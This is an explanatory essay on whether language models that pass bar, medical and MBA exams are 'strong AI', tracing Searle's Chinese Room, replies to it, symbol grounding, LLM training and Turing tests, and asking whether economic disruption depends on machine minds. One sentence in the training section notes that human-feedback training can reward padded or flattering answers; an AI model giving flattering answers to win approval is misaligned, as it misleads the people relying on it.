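# Whether AI that writes fluently and passes exams is "strong AI", and whether that matters for the economy

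## The exam results and the two meanings of "strong AI"

In philosophy, "strong AI" is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and really understands, merely because it runs the program. In engineering and the press, it usually means a machine that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks a person can do, which is now more commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The two meanings became badly confused after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a language model, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Within weeks, people were giving it professional exams. Some who read the results concluded that machines now think, while others concluded that machines had become good at sounding as if they do. People on both sides then drew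 conclusions about jobs.

### The exams of 2022 and 2023

The first result was in law. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) describes a test of GPT-3.5, a model of the generation behind ChatGPT, on the multiple-choice part of the exam that nearly all American lawyers must pass before they may practise. The model got 50.3% of a full practice paper right, where guessing would give 25%. It did not pass overall, but it reached the passing rate in two subjects, Evidence and Torts. When the researchers had the model rank the options, the right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time. They predicted that a language model would pass this part of the exam in the near future.

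In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated full bar exam, including essays, compared with 213 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles of test-takers, but a later reanalysis, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), ranked GPT-4 much lower.

In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 350 sample questions from the three-stage US medical licensing exam, leaving out questions with images. Physicians graded each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. On the questions in their original multiple-choice wording, ChatGPT scored 55.8%, 59.1% and 61.3% on the three stages, excluding indeterminate answers. The pass mark is around 60%. With indeterminate answers included, the scores fall to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%. An examiner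 would not exclude a human candidate's vague answers, so the paper's summary, "at or near the passing threshold", is generous. The result was still startling for a program that had no special medical training and could not look anything up.

The business school result is the most instructive because the examiner printed ChatGPT's answers. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT questions from Wharton's final exam in operations management and awarded it a B to B-. One question asked for the slowest step in an iron-ore plant, and the answer earned an A+. Another concerned a cranberry plant with five docks, each of which unloads a 75-barrel truck in about eight minutes. ChatGPT calculated that the docks could handle 300 barrels an hour, but the correct figure is 2,812.5. It still named the right bottleneck, a dryer that handles 600 barrels an hour, even though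 its own figure made the docks slower. Terwiesch gave the answer a C, though a marker who looked only at the final line would have given it full credit.

Eka Roivainen, a Finnish clinical psychologist, gave ChatGPT five verbal parts of the most widely used adult intelligence test (*I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, Scientific American). Its estimated verbal IQ was 155, higher than 99.9% of the Americans whose scores set the test's scale. But when Roivainen then asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, ChatGPT replied that it lacked the context to tell. Sergey Ivanov of Amazon Web Services estimated its IQ at 83, which Fast Company Middle East reported under the headline *ChatGPT has an IQ of 83, yet it's coming for our jobs*. The two estimates differ by 72 points, which is a reason to be careful with either.

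Few of the first reports were careful. Global News' *ChatGPT passes exams for MBA courses and medical licences* began by asking readers whether they feared for their jobs and ended with the thought that humans no longer "have the market cornered on intelligence and creativity". In a few hundred words, it linked passing exams to intelligence and unemployment. On the forum LessWrong, one contributor titled a post *2022 was the year AGI arrived*, and a commenter replied that it had not. Quillette's essay *ChatGPT and the Future of the Professions* described ChatGPT as "a somewhat buggy, well-mannered artificial general intelligence".

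The opposite reaction started from how these models work. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, called GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, "a jumped-up autocomplete", but also reported that the psychologist Taylor Webb was shocked by how many IQ-style puzzles it could solve. Roivainen suspected that ChatGPT had responded to the riddle by using facts about people called Sebastian instead of reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the general argument that predicting text is too simple an aim to produce real cognition, so memorised patterns explain the behaviour better. They think this argument rests on misconceptions about what such training can produce.

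The two camps sometimes made compatible claims, one about what ChatGPT could do and the other about whether it was sentient. The Quillette essay that credited ChatGPT with general intelligence also firmly denied that it was sentient, and held that a useful level of general intelligence does not require sentience.

### How companies train a language model

Training begins with a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and then revises that list based on the surrounding text, so that "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the network outputs a probability for every token that could follow.

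The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network to make that token slightly more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Nobody has to label anything by hand because each token serves as the correct answer for the tokens before it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Repeating this process over trillions of tokens produces what engineers call a base model.

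A base model continues text instead of answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of asking one for the capital of France. The model may well respond by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, even though it contains the knowledge needed to answer, because in its training text one quiz question usually follows another.

Training on human feedback turns the base model into one that replies. People choose the better of two answers, many times over. A smaller network learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well. A known weakness of this method is that padded or flattering answers can also get high scores. ChatGPT had already been trained this way when it took its exams, so even in 2022 "it only predicts the next word" was an incomplete description.

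Training on checkable tasks came into wide use later. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and a program checks the answer or tests the code. Training then makes whatever led to success more likely next time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that developed elaborate step-by-step reasoning through such rewards, without human preference data, and calls this the dominant approach to building reasoning models and agents. This matters for the charge of imitation because the reward depends on a correct result, whether or not any person would have reached it the same way.

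An agent is a language model that developers have set up to work towards a goal in steps, using tools. The model writes a command, other software carries it out in a browser or a code editor, the result comes back as text, and the model writes the next command. This setup is mostly a way of using a model, though developers also train models inside such loops, for example by rewarding them for finding a fact.

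People who asked this question in January 2023 were asking about a different kind of system from today's. The ChatGPT that Kung and colleagues tested handled only text and had no access to the internet. The leading systems of late 2026 also handle images and sound, write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, use other software for tasks they do poorly, carry out long tasks and prove new theorems. Keller and Eisenmann note that as early as 2025, language models performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

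Progress has still been uneven. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on an international scientific assessment, recorded the largest gains in mathematics, programming, the natural sciences and autonomous operation, and these came increasingly from refinements made after the initial training. The same systems could still fail at counting objects. The gains are very good evidence about capability. Whether they are evidence of a mind depends on what one would accept as such evidence, and the history of the term "strong AI" makes that harder to settle.

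### From Searle's thesis to Kurzweil's forecast

The philosopher John Searle drew the original distinction between weak and strong AI, two views of computer models of thought, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, which Searle did not dispute. According to strong AI, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind".

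Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story never says so. Enthusiasts claimed that the program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle rejected both claims, arguing that a person who knew no Chinese could follow written rules for matching Chinese symbols and produce perfect answers without understanding any of them.

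Strong AI in Searle's sense is therefore a claim about programs, not a level of performance that a machine can approach by scoring higher. Searle thought that machines could think, since he considered brains to be machines, and he allowed that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. But he denied that running a program could ever be enough. Even a robot with a mind would prove strong AI right only if it had that mind because of its program, rather than because of what it was made from.

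Searle himself uses "strong AI" somewhat loosely in the 1980 paper. In the abstract he describes it as the attempt "literally to create intentionality artificially", which sounds more like a project, something people can make progress on, than a thesis.

In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil described strong AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence" and said that the hardware for it would exist by 2020. He estimated that a functional equivalent of all the regions of the brain would need roughly 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and he expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by about 2020. A post from the same month on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, quotes his term for the opposite, "narrow" AI, meaning machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence at specific tasks. The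 meaning of "strong" had shifted from Searle's contrast with "weak" AI, which concerned what a computer model is good for, to a contrast based on how many things a machine can do.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, did more than anyone to spread the term AGI. According to his *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 and needed a title. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". (Goertzel learned years later that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997.) Kurzweil's "strong AI" meant nearly the same thing, but Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because it already had a meaning in philosophy and implied that existing systems were weak. That seemed rude to the systems' creators and odd for a chess champion like Deep Blue. Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general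 ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. That echo may have done some harm, because it encourages people to see a high test score as a step towards AGI.

Goertzel summarises the philosophical meaning of "strong AI" as the view that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. Searle attacked a slightly different idea, that the program itself is enough for a mind. Tyler's *Against Strong AI* takes weak AI to be the idea that machines only act as though they think, whereas Searle used the term for a view about research tools. Small slips like these led people to use "strong AI" for a theory of mind, a test of behaviour and a level of skill.

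People soon mixed the two ideas again under the new name, though Goertzel had tried to leave the question of consciousness behind with the old one. OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent when it released its model Astra in September 2026, and Musser asked in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* what the word still meant. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superintelligence or something like "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" Philosophers have kept the 1980 sense of "strong AI". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* defines it as the view that suitably programmed computers can understand language and have other mental capabilities.

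### Four cases

Having a mind is different from having general ability, and the quickest way to see this is to look for things that have one without the other.

| | Can do most or all cognitive tasks | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a mind** | An adult | A small child |
| **Has no mind** | A room that does every office job | A pocket calculator |

Adults can learn most kinds of cognitive work, and they have thoughts and experiences while they do it. This is probably why people treat the two properties as one. Before 2022, almost everything that could draft a contract was a person, so it was safe to infer that anything with that ability also had thoughts and experiences.

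A two-year-old can see a dog, want it, fear it, and mean the dog when she says "dog". She would score nothing on the bar exam, and GPT-3.5 would beat her on any written test, but hardly anyone thinks this counts against her having a mind. Failing exams is therefore poor evidence that a mind is absent, which is a reason to question how strongly passing them suggests that one is present.

Suppose clients push invoices, contracts, spreadsheets and complaints through a slot in a room, and finished work comes back at the standard of a competent office. The room also takes phone calls and learns the new tax rules when they change, but nothing in it understands or feels anything. It comes very close to AGI under the capability definition, and may fully qualify, depending on how much cognitive work lies outside offices, but it is not strong AI under Searle's definition.

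Functionalists will say that this supposition makes no sense, because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role in a system, just as a doorstop is anything that holds a door open. If the processes inside the room play all the roles that beliefs and intentions play in an office worker, a functionalist will say that the room has beliefs and intentions. Even if functionalists are right, "has general ability" does not mean "has a mind", just as "has a heart" would not mean "has kidneys" even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys. Anyone who claims that general ability always brings a mind with it has to argue for that, because it doesn't follow from the definition of "strong AI".

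Searle wrote that his car and adding machine understand nothing because "they are not in that line of business". Musser describes pocket calculators as superhuman but narrow. Both descriptions are correct, and neither depends on the other.

Arguments about the Chinese room tend to depend on four words that people use interchangeably: understanding, intentionality, consciousness and intelligence. Searle uses "understanding" to mean grasping what something means, which he could do with English sentences but not Chinese ones. Many researchers settle for functional understanding, the ability to use information correctly across varied and unfamiliar tasks, with no claim about experience. Intentionality is a technical term for being about something, as a belief can be about Paris, and has no special connection to intending. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting chocolate.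 *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a workable definition of general intelligence as skill in using information to reach many different goals in many different settings. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees and varies along many dimensions, and the definition doesn't mention a mind.

The table does not show every way these properties can occur separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program might understand language without being conscious, and a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language. Searle later restated his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as intentionality, but according to the same entry, his original argument does not directly support this step.

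### The two questions

Separating the terms reduces the dispute about the exams to two questions, each with one part about minds and one about ability.

1. Does passing professional exams, or scoring well on an IQ test, show that a language model understands, and does so merely because it runs its program? Does it show that the model can do most or all of the cognitive tasks a person can do?

2. Does economic disruption, meaning a large and fast change in employment, wages, prices or the organisation of work, depend on either answer? Take two systems that do the same work equally well, at the same price, and suppose that only one of them has a mind: would employers, workers or customers end up anywhere different? Then take two systems that are equally good at one set of jobs, and suppose that only one of them can also do nearly everything else: how much of the disruption needs the broader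 one?

The history of the calculator bears on whether AI must be "strong" to affect the economy. Terwiesch recalls that, before computing devices, many firms employed hundreds of people to multiply numbers and invert matrices by hand. The machines that took over this work had no minds or general ability, but the value of the skill still fell dramatically.

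## The Chinese Room argument, premise by premise

The Chinese Room argument bears on half of the first question, whether a computer that gives good answers understands them merely because it runs its program. Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He thought anyone could test a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if their own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work.

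### The room and the rulebook

Roger Schank's program held a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in a restaurant, from which it could infer that the man never ate his burnt hamburger.

Searle imagines running such a program himself while locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He follows rules in English for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another by their shapes, and for choosing which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions", or that they call the rules "a program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". After a while the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody reading his answers could tell them from a native speaker's.

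The people outside also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about them as any English speaker would. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he knows that a story is about a hamburger only when it is in English. Searle concludes that neither good answers nor the program behind them is enough for understanding, because the man has both in Chinese and understands none of it.

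The rulebook would have to be much more than a phrase book, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues using arithmetic. A Chinese speaker outside could ask for the product of any two numbers, such as four and thirty-seven. No finite book can list every answer, so the rulebook must contain a method for multiplying. The man would then be multiplying without knowing it. Alan Turing had already described someone in this position in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a person following written instructions who need not know that the symbols are chess moves.

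### The narrow argument and the wide one

The encyclopedia separates two arguments that people often run together. The narrow one stays close to the story:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The logic is sound as long as both premises are about the same thing. The first premise covers *anything* that runs the program, so a single exception refutes it. Searle later wrote in Scientific American (1990) that strong AI "admits of a simple and decisive refutation", which readers could try for themselves with any language they did not know.

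The first premise is a fair statement of strong AI in Searle's sense, but one can believe in machine understanding without accepting it. The AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt distinguished "logical" strong AI, on which any program that passes the test of conversation must understand, from "empirical" strong AI, on which it is possible to build a programmed computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. They thought Searle had refuted the first and left the second untouched. Someone who thinks understanding requires speed or a camera as well as the right program can accept Searle's conclusion and still expect computers in a data centre to understand.

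The second premise assumes a program that can pass for a Chinese speaker. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the whole argument because no program came close to doing so. That objection is much weaker now, and the premise only ever required that such a program be possible. It is also hard to deny that the man fails to understand Chinese, because he could not say in English what any of the Chinese stories is about. Most of the replies exploit a difference between the first premise, which concerns whatever runs the program, and the second, which concerns the man.

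Searle's wide argument does not seem to need the Chinese Room story. Here, syntax means the form of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and semantics means what the symbols stand for.

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Minds have semantic contents, so that a belief about rain is about rain.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore no program is by itself enough for a mind.

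The first premise is true of a program printed on paper, but a computer running the program is a physical machine in which voltages cause other voltages. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument with a recipe: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle's answer, from 1980, is that the same program can run on water pipes, or on toilet paper and small stones, so if some machine does understand, it does so because of something special about that machine and not because of the program. That is a good answer to strong AI in its strict form, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular electronic computer understands. That would require knowing which physical properties matter, and Searle says only that they must match the causal powers of the brain.

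In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation exists only relative to an observer. He thought that, with enough ingenuity, one could interpret the molecules in a wall as running the word processor Wordstar. Chalmers, Ned Block and others replied that a computer differs from a wall because its program also describes what it would have done with different input. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend a more careful version of Searle's claim. They accept that real mechanisms constrain which computational descriptions fit them, but argue that somebody still has to choose what counts as a state and where the system ends.

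Few people reject the second premise outright, though Daniel Dennett came close. He held that saying a person or a machine has beliefs "about" something is a way of predicting behaviour, not a report of an inner property. On that view, a computer whose behaviour we can predict this way has beliefs about things in the same sense that people do.

The argument depends on the third premise. Logic gives it some support, because a logician who invents a formal language has to specify the meanings of its symbols separately from the rules for combining them. But the philosopher Georges Rey points out that symbols can have meanings even if the rules for handling them never mention those meanings. Whether the symbols in a running computer have meanings is the point in dispute, and Searle's evidence that they don't is the Chinese Room thought experiment. So the wide argument can't support the narrow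 one if the thought experiment proves less than Searle thought.

### Is the man the right place to look?

According to the systems reply, which Searle first heard at Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. The man corresponds to a computer's processor, and nobody has claimed that a processor understands Chinese on its own.

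Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle argued that if the man does not understand Chinese, the system cannot either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step does not follow. A person can lack an ability that some part of him has. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and Turing scholar, gives the example of catching a cricket ball, when modules in the brain solve tensor equations that most cricketers could not solve on paper. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) agrees that "the system does not understand" does not follow from "the man does not", but takes the story to show that anyone who thinks the system understands has to explain how, given that the part handling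 the symbols does not. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) also holds that after Searle the idea of understanding by symbol manipulation is "in doubt and would require positive support".

Searle anticipated that the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are not remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that describes what the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols. Searle assumes that the Chinese subsystem knows no more than the man does, which is the point in dispute.

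Searle's other reply was that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, then stomachs would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. This counts against anyone who finds understanding in every program, but it has less force against someone who finds it only in systems that can discuss hamburgers, infer who ate one and correct their own mistakes, because stomachs can't do any of these things.

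Several philosophers, including David Cole, Tim Maudlin and Chalmers, prefer a variant called the virtual mind reply. They claim that running the program might create a further mind that understands Chinese, as distinct from the man, paper and rulebook as a video game character is from the console. Cole asks how the room would answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not give Searle's height or breakfast. If the program also handled Korean, its Korean answers might describe different memories and deny any knowledge of Chinese. If there are minds behind these answers, they are distinct from each other and from Searle's, so his own failure to understand is irrelevant. Maudlin concluded that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at once.

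This reply is weak because it depends on the word "if". A game console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese alongside a dim one who speaks only English, but hardly anyone thinks that either of them understands anything. Distinct personalities show that a program can keep two sets of answers apart, but not that it has produced two minds. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's calculations could produce an understanding that has no effect on his own consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) supports Searle by asking readers to compare two tellings of one joke. Searle may laugh when he hears it in English, but when it is told in Chinese he hands out the symbols a native speaker would use to show amusement without being amused himself.

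A defender of virtual minds can reply that the joke was never addressed to Searle. The narrow argument is therefore not a proof, because a second mind remains possible, but the exchange gives no reason to believe in one except the quality of the answers. Turing's imitation test raises the separate question of how much we can infer from good answers about whatever produces them.

### Robots and the symbol grounding problem

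Perhaps the man does not know the Chinese word for hamburger because nothing has ever connected it with a hamburger for him. This idea leads to the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale. On this view, the computer's symbols will acquire meanings if it is put inside a robot that has a camera and arms and can walk about, hammer nails and eat.

Searle pointed out that accepting this reply means giving up strong AI, because if understanding needs causal contact with the world, running a program is not enough for it. He also denied that the robot would understand. If he were inside it, some of the Chinese symbols he received would come from the camera, and some that he handed out would move the legs. He would not know this and would simply have more symbols to match.

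Bishop and Nasuto make the same point by following a signal through a modern robot. Sensors turn light or pressure into voltages, a converter turns those into digital values, the program works on the values, and motors turn the results into movement. Only the program's step is computation, and it handles only numbers. They think consciousness depends on physical processes that organise and maintain themselves, as metabolism does. Because they think an artificial system might have such processes, they do not rule out machines with minds.

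This argument would also imply that people understand nothing, unless someone can say why it doesn't apply to them. Ray Kurzweil objected that a brain works by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves. Neurons also have no direct contact with the things a person thinks about, such as hamburgers. Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the computational theory of mind, made a more precise objection. He said Searle shows that a little man passing notes inside the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, and then concludes that no connection would work. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was.

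The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. The problem is how the symbols in a system can come to mean something other than more symbols. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to further definitions. Harnad thinks the solution requires senses and the ability to act. Yet he also defends Searle against the systems reply, and in 2012 he argued that even a robot with well-grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

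Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models. In their version, an octopus taps a cable that carries messages between two islanders, learns the patterns and begins to impersonate one of them. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, the octopus gets by in small talk but has nothing useful to offer when the other islander needs help with a bear. The same textbook sets out three replies. The first is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which text reveals, and that people grasp "justice" and "prime number" without having perceived either. The second is that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. The third, from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, is that the question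 is empirical, and that researchers should check whether a model's internal states have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide rather than rely on thought experiments alone.

Today's agents are also less isolated than the octopus. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has learned something about what "delete" means from the result of its own action, as well as from text people wrote. But that result usually comes back to it as text, and Searle would say the text is only more symbols for the man in the room to manipulate.

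The robot reply therefore changes the argument's conclusion more than it refutes the argument. If programs lack understanding because they lack grounding, strong AI in Searle's sense is false, but a machine suitably connected to the world might still understand.

### Can anyone trust their intuitions about the room?

Block objected in 1980 that the argument depends on an intuition that certain things do not think, and that such intuitions are sometimes wrong. In 1990 Paul and Patricia Churchland offered a parallel case in the same issue of Scientific American as an article by Searle. A man in a dark room waves a magnet. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the man declares the theory false. He is wrong because he waves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light, which oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second.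 The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing computation down until nobody recognises it as understanding.

Other stories prompt the opposite intuition. Pinker cites one about aliens who cannot believe that humans think once they learn that human heads are full of meat. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it absurd that squirting chemicals at one another added up to somebody who understood English.

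Maudlin, though no ally of Searle, thinks slowness is irrelevant. Meeting creatures who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Searle can also say that his main premise rests on the man's own knowledge that he cannot follow the stories, not on a hunch about strange objects. Larry Hauser suggests that the man may understand without being aware of it, but a man who can't say whether a story is about a hamburger or a funeral does not understand it in any ordinary sense.

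The objection is much stronger against the next step of the argument. Searle replaces the man's symbols with a vast arrangement of water pipes that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and he says that the pipes obviously do not understand either. But nobody has first-person knowledge of being a set of pipes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this verdict relies on an older intuition, which Leibniz appealed to when he imagined walking through a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Someone walking through a brain in the same way would also find nothing that looks like understanding.

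### What changes when the program is a trained network

Schank's team wrote its restaurant script by hand, whereas a language model's rules come from training and have structure that no programmer put there. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark had long argued that this difference matters. They accepted Searle's verdict on programs like Schank's but thought that networks were a different case.

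The journalist Robert Wright thinks the Chinese Room argument has been refuted. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, he asks readers to picture a graph that plots how deadly an animal is on the horizontal axis and how fast it is on the vertical. A rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so the two small venomous animals are closer together on the map. A language model builds a similar map during training, with thousands of dimensions instead of two, and uses it to produce its answers. Wright argues that such a map connects words with meanings, which Searle said no program could do. If Searle insisted on a link to real apples as well, Wright would point to models that accept images, which can name an apple seen through a phone's camera and suggest desserts.

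Wright's conclusion depends on his definition of understanding as processing information with structures that do the same jobs as those in a human brain that understands. He acknowledges that if understanding requires experience, nobody can tell whether these systems have it. He also says that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, but the paper does mention it briefly when discussing what an artificial machine might produce. Wright makes a good case that language models have some functional understanding, but Searle's argument was not about that kind of understanding.

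Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, makes a more cautious case. Kim argues that the Chinese Room is "implementation-dependent" because it persuades through the picture of a man leafing through a book, whereas the trolley problem, a choice between one life and five, works just as well with a driverless car. The picture assumes that a designer wrote the rules in advance, that the symbols have no relations beyond those the book lists, and that nothing in the system registers what it is working on. Kim cites research on the inside of trained networks against each assumption, and proposes splitting understanding into three parts: capturing the structure of the world, having access to one's own states, and having experiences. The man in the room has experiences, but the system captures almost none of the world's structure and has almost no access to its own states. Language models capture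 a good deal of that structure and have a little access to their own states, but nobody knows whether they have experiences. Kim does not claim to refute Searle, and allows that the formal argument may survive.

Kim is probably right about why the story persuades people, but the description of the room fits Schank's programs better than it fits Searle's stipulation. A rulebook that let the man pass for a native speaker on every topic would have to be structured. It would need a method for multiplying, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* shows, and presumably a way to track where each character in a story was. Searle never said how the book was organised, only that the man could have "any formal program you like".

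Searle's defenders can reply that the man in the room could run a language model by hand. The model is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, so given its numbers and the instructions for combining them, he could work out the next token without learning a word of Chinese. He could even do the training himself, adjusting each number as the rules direct, so it makes no difference that nobody wrote the finished numbers. Searle made the same argument in 1980 against the proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, when he said that the man could do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

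A model the size of GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and needs roughly two operations for each of them to produce one token. Doing these by hand at one operation a second, without sleep, the man in the room would need about 11,000 years per token. That doesn't refute a thought experiment about what is possible in principle, but it should make anyone wary of claiming to see at a glance whether such a process would amount to understanding.

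Searle also tried spreading the work over many people, in a "Chinese gym" where each person plays the part of a neuron. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had published a similar idea in a 1961 story, in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Copeland argues in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym* that the new versions of the argument are fallacious. We can't conclude that the stadium doesn't understand Portuguese just because no single student does, since a person can understand English although no single neuron does.

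Hand calculation therefore preserves the premise that a person could run any program, trained or written, without understanding. But the person's lack of understanding still doesn't show that the whole system lacks it. Trained networks make this systems reply more plausible. In 1980 its supporters could only point to the room as a whole, but now they can identify particular structures in the calculation that serve some of the functions that knowledge of tigers or cities serves in a person. Searle's argument still defeats the claim that the right program *guarantees* understanding. People who cite it to show that language models understand nothing need a further argument about the machines themselves.

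### Perfect answers without understanding

Searle grants at the start that the man's answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native speakers, and this is the most important part of the story for the economic question. He never predicted that computers would fall short. He wrote that his desk adding machine had calculating capacities but no intentionality, and he thought a machine could likewise handle all of Chinese without intentionality. He also did not object to weak AI.

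His Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus criticized AI on different grounds, arguing in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that formal rules could not capture key features of human mental life. Critics who argue this way expect machines to fail at certain tasks and must explain it when they succeed. Searle's argument does not depend on how well machines perform, so he had nothing to explain when language models passed the bar exam. Even the Churchlands, who opposed him in *Scientific American*, shared this starting point. They noted that a standard digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed relation between inputs and outputs.

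Searle therefore did not argue that a lack of real understanding will make a language model break down on unfamiliar cases. That claim may be true, but it concerns functional understanding, and only tests of performance can support it.

Suppose a firm uses the Chinese Room to answer letters from its Chinese customers. Searle stipulates that the replies are as good as a native speaker's, even though the man inside cannot read them. If a computer can run the same rules in a few seconds for a few cents, it can compete with the clerks who do understand the letters and could lower their wages, even if the Chinese Room argument is sound.

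## What good answers can prove about the system that gives them

Searle assumed that the Chinese Room's answers were perfect and asked what might still be missing. People outside the room can judge it only by its answers, which is how Alan Turing had proposed judging machines thirty years earlier.

### Turing's game and the 2025 result

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" and then replaced it. If the everyday use of "machine" and "think" settled the matter, he wrote, one could answer the question with a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He instead described a game in which a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often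 if a machine took the man's place.

The standard is therefore how well a man does at the same pretence. People often quote a different standard, in which judges are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those figures come from Turing's separate prediction about the machines of around 2000.

Most researchers today leave out the man and the woman from Turing's original game and have a person and a machine both claim to be human. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe such an experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with first results released in March 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which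 was the person. Half of the 1,023 games lasted eight messages or fewer.

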